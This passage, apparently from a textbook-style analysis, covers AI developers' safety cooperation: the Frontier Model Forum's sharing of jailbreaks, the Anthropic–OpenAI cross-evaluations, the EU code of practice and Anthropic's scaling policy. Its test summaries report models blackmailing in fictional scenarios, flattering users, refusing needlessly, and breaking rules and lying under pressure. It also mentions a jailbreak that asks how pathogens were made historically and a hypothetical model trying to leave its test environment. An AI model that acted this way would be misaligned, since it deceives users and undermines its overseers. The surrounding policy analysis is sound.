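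In the meantime they practised sharing less sensitive material. Anthropic had published several jailbreaks, techniques for getting past a model's safeguards, and OpenAI had published reports on people who misused its models. The Forum briefed members on the lessons and helped notify researchers at the other companies. Sharing material that was already public was a small first step of the kind Osgood recommended.

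The agreement covers three kinds of information. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting training data. The second is threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including details of who is behind them. The third is what members learn about dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or hacking, or to act without human control. Sharing is voluntary, and only member companies receive the information.

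The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses of shared information, all related to safety and security. They include testing models, improving safeguards and training a model to close a known safety gap. The Forum also set up legal and technical arrangements to protect intellectual property and comply with competition law.

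Suppose Alder, one of the two invented companies from earlier sections, discovers that several companies' models will explain how to make a pathogen if the user asks how people made it in the past. Alder can send the prompt to Birch through the Forum. Birch may then use it to test its own model, train the model to refuse, and search for customers who have tried the same trick. Birch is not allowed to use the prompt in a sales presentation about the weaknesses of Alder's model. This restriction makes it less risky for Alder to be candid, if Birch respects it.

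### What members can see of each other

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared all three kinds of information, including security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Three months later, the Forum said that this exchange had led to concrete improvements at member companies. These are the Forum's claims about its own members, and it did not say in either document how many items the companies had shared, which company had contributed most, or which flaws had been fixed as a result.

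Members know more than the public does, but not everything. A month after Alder sends Birch the pathogen prompt, Alder can test whether it still works on Birch's public model. But if Birch discovered a different jailbreak in March and kept quiet about it, Alder has no similar way to find out.

The prisoner's dilemma from the earlier section shows how much it matters whether withholding is noticed. Suppose the sender loses 1 point and the recipient gains 3 each time a warning is shared, so that two companies that both share gain 2 points each per round. Birch saves 1 point by withholding a warning. If Alder always notices and stops sharing for good, Birch does at least as well by sharing if, as before, it gives the next round at least one-third of the weight of the present one. If Alder has only a 10% chance of noticing, that minimum rises to 0.83.

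The Forum acknowledges the problem in general terms, saying that information sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. A participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* was more specific, complaining that outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum will enforce its agreement because the full text is not public. The same participant was glad that the Forum exists. Companies might let rivals read safety research that they would never publish, since sharing it privately carries less risk of commercial harm and bad publicity.

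### Shared terms and separate thresholds

The Forum has also produced definitions and descriptions of practice. A technical report on the Frontier Model Forum home page describes how the industry currently carries out "frontier capability assessments", which are procedures for finding out whether a model could increase risks such as biological attacks or advanced hacking. The Forum has issued briefs on reporting the results of biological safety tests and on thresholds for safety frameworks. Members have used the sharing agreement to develop test datasets and guidance for prompts with both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cyber-security.

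The 2026 brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is a continuing exchange that helps companies prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it. Incident response is the work of containing the damage. If one of Alder's models tried and failed to leave its test environment, the Forum would generally prefer Alder to share this near miss voluntarily, and would reserve compulsory reports for more serious events. The Forum also argues that sharing information with other companies should not trigger a duty to report to a regulator, because such a duty would lead members to share less.

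That is a reasonable worry, but the members have an obvious interest in the conclusion. Under such rules, five competitors might hear about Alder's near miss while the government and Alder's customers did not. The Forum says it is exploring suitable ways to share information with governments. Doing so would reduce the problem, though the companies would still have discretion over what they share.

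None of this work has given the members a common threshold, as their differing policies on hacking show. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that three of the founders planned a separate standards body.

### A common opponent

One known use of the Forum is more commercial. In April 2026 Hindustan Times carried a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to detect Chinese competitors that extract large numbers of answers from American models (*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*). A developer can train a cheaper model on those answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

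The companies have a safety argument, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards against helping someone make a pathogen. They also have a lot of money at stake. According to an unnamed source in the report, American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs the country's AI laboratories billions of dollars in profit every year. Attempts to extract a model's abilities may well count as threats under the agreement, but sharing information about them is poor evidence of trust between the members. Each member gives up little by sharing and gains when a rival helps to stop a third party from undercutting them all. Chinese developers might be useful partners in a wider exchange about jailbreaks, but they have reason to see the Forum as an alliance against them.

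### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

The second exchange involved only Anthropic and OpenAI. In June and early July 2025, each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which were already on the market. The testers used the public application programming interface (API), through which outside software sends requests to a model. Each company switched off some of the filters around its own models that would have blocked the tests.

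The two companies did not have equal access to each other's models. OpenAI (2025) could quote and compare the reasoning that Opus 4 wrote out before answering. Anthropic explained in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) that it had to leave out tests that needed access to a model's private reasoning.

Anthropic focused on how models behave in difficult invented situations. It checked whether they would help with crime and terrorism, agree excessively with users (sycophancy), try to preserve themselves, or leak information about wrongdoing to the press. An AI "auditor" built on Claude played users and organisations over long conversations, and another Claude model scored the replies, in most cases without being told which model had written them. The main scores combined about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with 250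 of 80 turns.

OpenAI tested whether models kept to their instructions when users tried to talk them out of it, whether they resisted jailbreaks, and how often they made up facts. It also used 13 scenarios, designed with Apollo Research, that tempted a model to break a rule and lie about it. It ran each scenario 100 times.

| Test | Tester | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3: about 4% of conversations. Sonnet 4: under 1% |
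| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | Anthropic | o3: 9% of runs. o4-mini: 1% |
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3: perfect scores |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. o3 and o4-mini declined far less often and made more errors |
| Rule-breaking and lying under pressure | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall |

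Anthropic found no model from either company to be severely misaligned. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 worried it most because, with suitable standing instructions, they gave detailed help with drug recipes and planning attacks, often after a simple direct request. Opus 4 showed many of the same faults but resisted such requests more. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy. In some conversations, models first urged a deluded user to seek help but later encouraged the delusion.

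Readers cannot use these results to rank the two companies. Anthropic ran most of its tests through software it had designed for Claude, which is almost certainly why GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes in using tools in about 6% of the conversations. Anthropic had also built the blackmail scenario around Claude's known weaknesses, and had to modify the scenario for o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's tests had the opposite bias, because its staff had developed several of them by searching for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. A good score for Claude on such a test may only mean that Claude has different weaknesses.

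### What the tests told each company

The two reports are most convincing where a company published findings that favored its rival. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned overall as its own models. OpenAI reported that Claude was slightly better than o3 at following its standing instructions when a user contradicted them. An automatic grader scored Claude below o3 and o4-mini on a jailbreak test, but OpenAI's researchers reread the answers and decided that most of the gap came from grading errors. This correction suggests that OpenAI was not only trying to embarrass Anthropic.

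OpenAI reported few surprises from Anthropic's tests of its models. The results supported its view that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are generally safer. The weaknesses the tests exposed, such as help with misuse, were mostly problems OpenAI was already working on. OpenAI found it useful to see its models in situations it had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing and conversations about spirituality. Bowman and colleagues wrote that Anthropic had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's tests, and had improved its methods by testing OpenAI's models. Neither company attributed a particular fix to the other's findings.

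Both companies also risked little. Customers had been using the models for some time, so a disastrous hidden flaw was unlikely. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 and Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4.1 before the reports appeared, so each could present some of the criticism as out of date. The companies also exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. In Kydd's terms, the stakes of this first round were low, and a developer in bad faith might have agreed to it too. Agreeing to a test of an unreleased model, and promising to publish whatever the rival found, would be better evidence of good faith.

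### Losing access to Claude

Anthropic's decision to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude became public on 1 August 2025, between the tests and the publication. Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation* reproduces part of the original WIRED report. Anthropic's spokesman said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tools before the launch of GPT-5, in direct violation of Anthropic's terms. Those terms forbid customers to use Claude to build a competing product or train a competing model.

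OpenAI replied that companies across the industry evaluate one another's systems to measure progress and improve safety. It called Anthropic's decision disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs. Claude* reports that Anthropic agreed such testing was normal and said OpenAI would keep access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Anthropic did not explain how this would work.

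The two companies therefore accepted the same exception but disagreed about what it covered. WIRED's sources said that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal systems and compared the models' answers on coding and creative writing, as well as on child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. OpenAI then used the results to adjust its own models. If it found that Claude handled conversations about self-harm better and trained GPT-5 to respond the same way, the public would get a safer chatbot, but Anthropic would also have helped a competitor improve its product.

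The Forum's list of permitted uses has the same weakness, because training a model to be safer also makes it more attractive to buyers. But members at least agreed on the list in advance. In the Claude dispute, Anthropic owned the model, interpreted the terms and imposed the penalty. A separate contract for safety testing, with an outside party to settle disagreements, would make it harder for either company to use access as leverage in a commercial dispute.

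Cooperation on safety survived this quarrel. The companies published their joint exercise less than four weeks later and thanked each other's researchers, though by then the testing was finished and cancelling would have achieved little. Both also remained in the Forum and were still exchanging information there in 2026, which is stronger evidence. OpenAI chose to leave its own API open. A strict Tit for Tat player would have closed it, and each company would have had less access to the other's models for any purpose.

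Business relations between developers stayed poor. Storyboard18's *Anthropic blocks xAI from using Claude, deepening rivalry in the AI race* reported in January 2026 that engineers at Elon Musk's xAI had lost access to Claude through the coding platform Cursor. An xAI co-founder told staff that Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors. After Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI said in August that it would stop supplying Cursor with models. According to CNA's *OpenAI to end agreement with SpaceX's AI coding tool Cursor*, OpenAI said it could not rely on SpaceX to follow its terms because Musk's companies had broken contracts before.

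OpenAI and Anthropic could keep safety separate from business partly because they already had a working relationship on safety, with named researchers on both sides and a shared forum. Musk's companies are not members of that forum. OpenAI drew on a record of commercial disputes when it judged whether it could trust SpaceX, and it might well judge a promise about safety tests by the same record.

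### From two companies to many

Both companies hoped that others would follow. OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* summarises an interview in which Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said such work was becoming more important as AI entered a "consequential" stage. Anthropic welcomed the precedent but expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of its testing, because they take a lot of organising and outside testers often lack experience with a rival's models.

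The number of tests also grows quickly as more companies take part. Two companies that test each other need two sets of tests. If all six Forum members each tested the other five, they would need 30 sets, and a group of nine would need 72. Anthropic prefers to publish its test materials so that any developer or outside evaluator can use them. This adds much less work as the group grows, but a company that tests its own model can keep a bad result to itself, which it could not do if a rival ran the test. OpenAI suggested that government institutes in the United States and Britain could help to standardise the tools. An institute that tested all nine companies would need only nine sets of tests and could use the same software for each.

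The Forum has chosen to expand gradually. In February 2026 it planned a pilot with developers outside its membership, and in May it was still working on the expansion. In June its executive director, Meserole (2026), told a congressional subcommittee that it had six member companies, the same six as before. None of the three developers that failed the Future of Life Institute's index are members.

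The companies that volunteer are probably those that already test carefully and expect to look respectable, so their good conduct is weak evidence of how the others would behave. Volunteering also committed OpenAI and Anthropic to little. They set no score that would have required a safeguard, and neither promised to withdraw a model if the other found something alarming. When Anthropic found that GPT-4.1 would help a simulated user plan an attack, it could publish the finding, but OpenAI still decided whether to keep selling the model.

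## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

In the European Union, a developer no longer makes the final decision on whether a model that fails a safety test stays on the market. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, came into force in August 2024. Two years later the AI Office, part of the European Commission, gained the power to demand changes to a model and fine its developer. The Act describes developers' duties only briefly. Anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU must document it, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

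The Act leaves open how much testing is enough and who should do it, and a code of practice supplies such details. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that refuses must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. At Seoul, a company that stayed away had no duties at all, so developers had a worse alternative to agreement in the Brussels negotiations.

### A text drafted by independent chairs

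Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. They worked in four groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. The AI Office appointed independent experts with no financial interest in the outcome to chair the groups. The chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

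The chairs wrote the text and the participants criticised it. The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024), and participants had two weeks to comment. The chairs received 354 responses and published a second draft on 19 December, followed by a third on 11 March 2025. Between drafts, they took questions and ran polls in working-group meetings, and met model developers in separate workshops. The Act called for a finished code by 2 May, but the chairs published it on 10 July. According to a closing message to participants, reproduced by the picture-agency association CEPIC, the process involved more than 1,400 stakeholders, 18 meetings and over 1,600 responses.

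The drafting process resembled the use of a single negotiating text at Camp David, where both governments had to accept the final draft. With the code, however, each company decided separately whether to sign. Campaigners and copyright holders were not signatories, so they could not threaten to refuse. The chairs therefore had a reason to satisfy developers, because a code that no large developer signed would have achieved little.

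The fullest record of the bargaining is Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), in which the chairs wrote that they had "attempted to find compromises" between developers, civil society and others. After many of the commitments, they explained what respondents had asked for and why they had changed the text. Acknowledging the other side's arguments like this is one remedy for reactive devaluation. But the chairs referred only to "providers" or "stakeholders", so readers cannot trace a change to a particular company.

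### Who tests a model before release

Developers and civil society disagreed most openly over outside evaluation. In *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2024) asked signatories to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before deploying a model with systemic risk, but left open when such testing was appropriate and who was qualified to do it.

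Some respondents wanted a stricter rule that made outside testing mandatory, and others wanted such testing to be entirely voluntary. According to the second draft, developers argued that there were still few capable evaluators, that outside tests could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule might turn into a system of official approval before release. They also argued that they could choose between internal and independent external testing, because Recital 114, one of the Act's introductory notes, mentions both.

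The chairs gave the developers much of what they wanted. Under the second draft, a developer needed an outside assessor only if it lacked the expertise to assess its model itself, or if it could not show that the model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. If it searched in good faith and found nobody qualified, it could rely on its own staff and explain why. It could also reject an assessor's recommendations if it recorded the disagreement in its report to the AI Office. That report was due only at release, which made it harder for the Office to use the report to decide whether a model could be released.

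Supporters of outside testing got better conditions for the tests that did take place. Assessors had to be independent and know the field. Developers had to give them enough time, information and access to the model, and let them report their results independently. After release, developers of closed models would have to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to punish researchers who looked for dangers in good faith and followed agreed rules. Few respondents had objected to testing after release, so developers probably gave up little by accepting this.

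A weakness of the second draft's test of added risk was that a company could skip the outside assessment if a similar model was already on sale, however poor that model's safeguards were. If Birch already sold a model that broke into ten of the twenty simulated networks, Alder could skip the assessment for a new model that did the same. A third company could then compare its model with Alder's. Stelling and colleagues later warned about such comparisons in companies' own frameworks.

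Both sides kept arguing over outside assessment after the third draft. The European think tank interface (2025) called stringent outside assessment vital and the question "fiercely contested". The law firm Slaughter and May reported that technology industry bodies still saw "serious issues", including burdensome outside assessments. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed the draft for making it harder for developers to exempt themselves, but criticised it for diluting other safeguards.

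The final code makes outside evaluation the general rule again. According to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a developer can avoid it only by showing that its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already met the code's requirements, or that the developer could not appoint a qualified evaluator. Alder's own expert staff would no longer be enough, and it would have to compare its model with one that complies. Developers kept the exemption for failing to find an evaluator, which could cover many models as long as evaluators remain scarce.

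They also won a less visible concession on what the regulator sees. The first draft required companies to send the AI Office the same safety report they used for their own decisions. Some respondents objected that company lawyers would then insist on approving any research into dangers before it began. The chairs removed the requirement from the second draft. The objection is plausible, but the change also allows a company to base its decisions on one document and send the regulator another, as long as the second is accurate.

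### Which risks every signatory must assess

The chairs also had to choose among the competing rankings of danger that the White House text had listed side by side. They could not include every risk, because developers had to assess each one on the main list.

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber-attacks | On the main list | Only large-scale, sophisticated attacks | On the main list |
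| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | On the main list | On the main list | On the main list |
| Loss of human control | On the main list | On the main list | On the main list |
| Automated AI research | On the main list | Part of loss of human oversight | No separate entry |
| Manipulation | Included loss of trust in the media | Only large-scale, harmful manipulation | On the main list |
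| Large-scale illegal discrimination | On the main list | On the main list, except for intentional misuse | A risk to consider |

In the second draft, the chairs said that for the main list they looked for harms that could spread quickly or be hard to reverse, and for risks that a model's developer could assess. The last criterion makes discrimination less likely to qualify, because it often depends on how a bank or an employer uses the model. The chairs also created a second list of risks that signatories only had to consider, including privacy, child sexual abuse material and major accidents. This gave groups another way to get a concern into the code if it didn't make the main list.

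The list of risks drew criticism both from those who wanted it longer and from those who doubted its more speculative entries. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the chairs had narrowed it since the first draft. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in three of the working groups, argued that the third draft moved away from the Act's purpose on transparency and fundamental rights. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* criticised the same draft for including risks outside an established scientific consensus. These opposing complaints show that the chairs had not adopted one side's ranking, though they do not prove that the text was fair.

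The code's final list of risks also differs from the developers' own lists. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, but the code it signed that summer requires it to treat harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Google's framework did not cover manipulation either when Google signed, but the company added it that September. On this point OpenAI's signature is a concession, while Google's seems closer to agreement, a difference that the public list of signatories does not show.

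Open weights caused less trouble than the developers' public quarrel suggests. The Act exempts models with open-source licences from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. In the first draft, the chairs required developers to protect weights against theft only if they had not released them. The White House commitments had the same limit, which had allowed Meta to sign them. The chairs asked how a developer could monitor a model after publishing its weights, but did not forbid publication.

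### Copyright from draft to draft

Developers disagreed with publishers, film companies, musicians and other rights holders over copyright. EU law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, unless the owner has reserved that right. The code had to specify what developers must do to find and respect these reservations.

All versions of the code relied on robots.txt, a file that website owners use to list the pages automated programs should not visit. The bargaining was over pirate sites, complaints, and works that a model memorizes.

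The first draft asked developers to keep their crawlers away from pirate sites, for example those on a watch list published by the Commission. The second draft covered only "widely known" sites that infringed copyright on a commercial scale and had no substantial legitimate use. According to *Code of practice for general-purpose AI, third draft*, a paper by the Swedish rights holders' alliance Rättighetsalliansen, the third draft covered only sites that a court or authority had recognised as pirate sites. The alliance pointed out that pirate sites are numerous and court cases slow. Relying on legal findings gives developers a clearer rule, since they no longer have to judge for themselves what counts as piracy. But a pirate site can also set up under a new name and remain open to crawlers until a court or authority recognises it as one.

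Rights holders did better on complaints at first. In the first draft, the chairs only encouraged developers to accept complaints. In the second, they made this a commitment, with an exception for small companies. ActuIA reported that in the third draft they let signatories refuse complaints that were "manifestly unfounded or excessive", particularly repetitive ones. A photographer with 5,000 pictures in a training set might reasonably send many similar complaints, which a developer could refuse if it read "excessive" broadly.

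The dispute about memorised works shows how changing what a rule targets can help one side. If a model sees a novel often enough in training, it may store long passages and repeat them on request. Under the second draft, developers would have promised their best efforts to prevent this "overfitting" during training. Communia (2025), which campaigns for wider access to culture, explains that the final code contains no such measure. Signatories must instead use proportionate safeguards to stop models from producing infringing copies. A developer might comply by blocking the novel's text in the model's output while leaving the stored passages in the model. This protects authors against copies but gives less support to those who object to the storage itself.

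Communia's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) had called the copyright terms "a mixed bag", but on these three points the changes after the second draft favoured developers. Rights holders could not stop the code, though they could still sue, because a code cannot change copyright law.

### Three chapters and a partial signature

The chairs published the final code as three chapters with different authors. Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025) wrote the one on copyright, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) wrote the one on safety and security, and the third covers transparency. A company can sign one chapter without the others, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it then cannot use the code to help prove compliance on the subjects it left out.

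Whether this leads to more agreement depends on what each company dislikes. In the following example, which leaves out the transparency chapter, signing a chapter saves a company legal work but commits it to terms more burdensome than the law alone.

| | Saving from signing | Extra cost to Alder | Extra cost to Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety chapter | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Copyright chapter | 2 | 5 | 0 |

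If the code were a single package, signing would save each company 5. Alder would refuse because its extra costs would be 6, and Birch would sign because its extra costs would be 4. With separate chapters, Alder signs the safety chapter and refuses the copyright chapter. Birch signs only the copyright chapter, because the safety chapter costs it more than it saves. Splitting the code therefore gains Alder's safety commitment but loses Birch's, because Birch no longer has to accept the safety chapter to get the savings from the copyright chapter.

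The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole code in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI was the only company to sign a single chapter, the one on safety. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba was on the list. The number 21 overstates the agreement on safety, because the safety chapter matters only to developers of the most advanced models, and many smaller signatories had to change nothing to accept it.

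Anthropic signed the code, saying it was consistent with principles of transparency and safety that the company had long supported. Google signed while warning that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. It also objected to any departures from existing copyright law and to requirements that might expose trade secrets. Google's signature fits the definition of compromise better than Anthropic's, because Google accepted terms it had openly criticized.

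When xAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign only the code's safety chapter, it said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code would harm innovation, and it called the copyright terms overreach. It therefore has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency. Alder makes the same choice in the example. By signing the safety chapter, xAI still accepted more detailed terms than those in its own framework, which the Midas Project had judged inadequate after the Seoul summit.

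Meta refused to sign any of the code's three chapters on 18 July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the Act. Meta remained subject to the Act, and *AI Act* (2025), by the French law firm UGGC Avocats, reports that the Commission had already announced stricter controls for companies that did not sign. Meta evidently preferred that scrutiny to the code's terms, though it had signed the White House and Seoul texts, which had no legal force. A promise that a regulator can enforce is a more serious commitment, so Meta's earlier signatures are little evidence that it is willing to be checked.

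### Two complaints and the replies

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor business lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model developers had privileged access. Developers had their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to make their case in large meetings and in writing.

The chairs were open about the workshops, and listed them in the second draft among the features of the process. The Act also treats the groups differently, since it lets the AI Office invite developers to help draw up a code and gives civil society a supporting role. The European Commission (2025) also planned workshops for civil society in the last round. There was a practical case for separate meetings too, because a developer may be willing to explain to a mediator why a test would reveal a trade secret, but not in front of its competitors.

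Access may still have made a difference. The chairs did not publish which company made which argument, so outsiders cannot compare what developers said in workshops with the changes that followed. The evidence from the drafts is mixed. The terms on pirate sites and memorised works became more favourable to developers, but developers lost part of what the second draft had given them on outside evaluation, even though the workshops continued.

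The second complaint, from Meta, was that the code went beyond the law. This is somewhat persuasive on outside evaluation, because the Act requires developers to evaluate their models and try to break their safeguards but doesn't say that outsiders must do it. The chairs replied that they based their rule on Recital 114, which they read as saying that outside testing is appropriate in some cases. Both readings are defensible, and a code that only repeated the Act would have left developers unsure what the Act required.

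The Commission's more general reply is that the code is voluntary, so a company that thinks a term exceeds the law can prove compliance another way. This answers the legal objection better than the practical one, because signing brings advantages. The European Commission (2025) promised signatories less paperwork and said it would focus enforcement on whether they kept to the code. Signatories do not gain immunity, however, because the drafts state that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

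### After the signatures

The AI Office now chairs a Signatory Taskforce meant to make companies apply the code consistently. Most signatories have joined, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that at the taskforce's fourth meeting, in July 2026, members discussed how information about a model's real-world use could supplement tests before release. They also discussed how developers should respect copyright reservations, an issue the chairs had supposedly settled a year earlier.

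Developers' duties have applied since August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now request documents, evaluate models itself, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $60 billion could be fined up to $1.8 billion. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and national authorities, and there are channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

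The Office quickly used its powers, sending developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler describes the supervision before August as "very cooperative" and takes the requests as a sign that the Office now expects companies to be ready. He is a lawyer whose firm represents developers, so he has first-hand knowledge but is not neutral.

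The code's agreed wording still needs interpretation. In October 2026 the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examined a single commitment, on who inside a company answers for systemic risk. Signatories must assign four roles: overseeing the risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring those who manage it, and providing assurance that the system works. The first draft had a simpler requirement for responsible people among the executives and on the board. Respondents wanted wording that suited differently organised companies, and the chairs agreed. The flexible wording made the code easier to sign, and fifteen months later the Commission published a legal analysis and a checklist to explain the commitment.

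There is little evidence that signing has changed conduct. Two days before enforcement began, OpenAI described how its safety practices matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). This is the company's own account, and it does not establish what OpenAI would have done otherwise. The code seems to have influenced company documents. OpenAI's second framework has a category for large-scale, sophisticated cyber-attacks, which is almost exactly how the chairs defined "cyber offence" in the code's second draft. But a new category in a document is weaker evidence of changed conduct than a delayed release or an additional test would be.

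Mistral is harder to judge. It signed the code in full, but had published no Seoul framework by the end of 2025 and failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment in 2026. It may have given the AI Office a thorough unpublished framework, or it may have done little. It would also be hard to attribute any improvement to the signature, because the Act binds Mistral either way. A fairer test would compare signatories with Meta, which did not sign but has the same legal duties, but this would require information that only the AI Office holds.

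### Trust in rivals or in the regulator

A company's duties under the code don't depend on what its rivals do. If Birch skips an evaluation, Alder must still run its own. The law replaces the reciprocity that keeps companies compliant in a purely voluntary agreement, which changes how much they need to trust each other.

In the first game between Alder and Birch, complying was worthwhile for each company only if it put the chance, p, of the other complying above two-thirds. Suppose that a company that ignores the rule expects to lose e points in fines, whatever the other does. Its expected payoff from ignoring the rule falls from 2 + p to 2 + p − e, while its expected payoff from complying is still 4p. Complying is therefore better when p is above (2 − e)/3. An expected fine of 1 point halves the trust needed, from two-thirds to one-third. If the expected fine is above 2 points, Alder should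 comply even if it is certain that Birch will not.

The expected fine is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. A fine of 20 points is an expected loss of 2 if the regulator catches one breach in ten, but only 0.2 if it catches one in a hundred. Developers therefore have to judge the AI Office instead of one another. They have to consider whether it can recognise a poor evaluation, whether it will fine a large American company, and whether it will treat Birch as strictly as Alder. They also have to trust it with their secrets. The chairs' earlier concessions on approval before release and on internal reports suggest developers came to the talks with limited confidence in the regulator.

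The drafts contained some measures that could build trust among developers. In the second draft, the chairs wanted companies to define their levels of risk on a comparable scale where possible, and proposed asking whether a company's framework was as rigorous as those of similar developers. They also encouraged companies to share evaluations. The third draft weakened these measures. LexisNexis (2025) reported that it dropped the performance indicators, and Hugging Face complained that it discouraged the sharing of evaluations and research data, which the second draft had supported.

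Under the code, each company mostly deals separately with the AI Office. Companies send the Office their full safety reports and may remove sensitive commercial details from any version they publish. The taskforce lets signatories discuss what a term means, but it does not entitle them to inspect each other's tests. A company that suspects a rival's outside evaluation was a formality can complain to the Office, but it may learn whether it was right only if the Office publishes its decision.

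## One company's concession and its rivals' answer

A developer can make a concession without waiting for a regulator or a joint text, then see whether its rivals respond, an approach Osgood recommended during the Cold War. Anthropic has done this twice. In 2023 it promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Rivals copied much of the policy containing that pledge, but Anthropic dropped most of the pledge in 2026. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI promised to do the same that day, but later settled on narrower terms.

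### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a series of levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each required. As GovAI explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Suppose tests suggested that a model in training would soon be able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and Anthropic had not finished its defences against misuse and theft. It would have had to stop training until the defences were ready, even if OpenAI carried on with a similar model.

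Anthropic could revise the policy, and it warned in the text that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. A rival could therefore read the pledge as either a promise or an opening offer.

Other leading developers followed with their own versions, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. They adopted the basic design, in which tests for dangerous capabilities trigger safeguards, and most of the frameworks METR compared at the end of 2025 contained conditions for halting development. The companies were less willing to make commitments that held regardless of what their rivals did. OpenAI and Google both left themselves room to do less if a rival was less careful. The frameworks are also imperfect evidence that the companies were reciprocating, because many of them had promised governments at Seoul that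 they would publish one.

Anthropic had begun to loosen its terms by May 2025. In 2023 it had promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, so that the next rule would be written before a more dangerous model went on sale. Obsolete reported that Anthropic then released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without publishing the promised detailed warning signs for ASL-4. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The change appeared in a marked-up document linked from the company's website, but not in the main list of changes, where a rival would have looked first.

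### Why Anthropic dropped it

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed Anthropic's promise to pause when it has no significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. According to Firstpost, it gave Business Insider a blunter explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic believes that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would carry on and set the pace.

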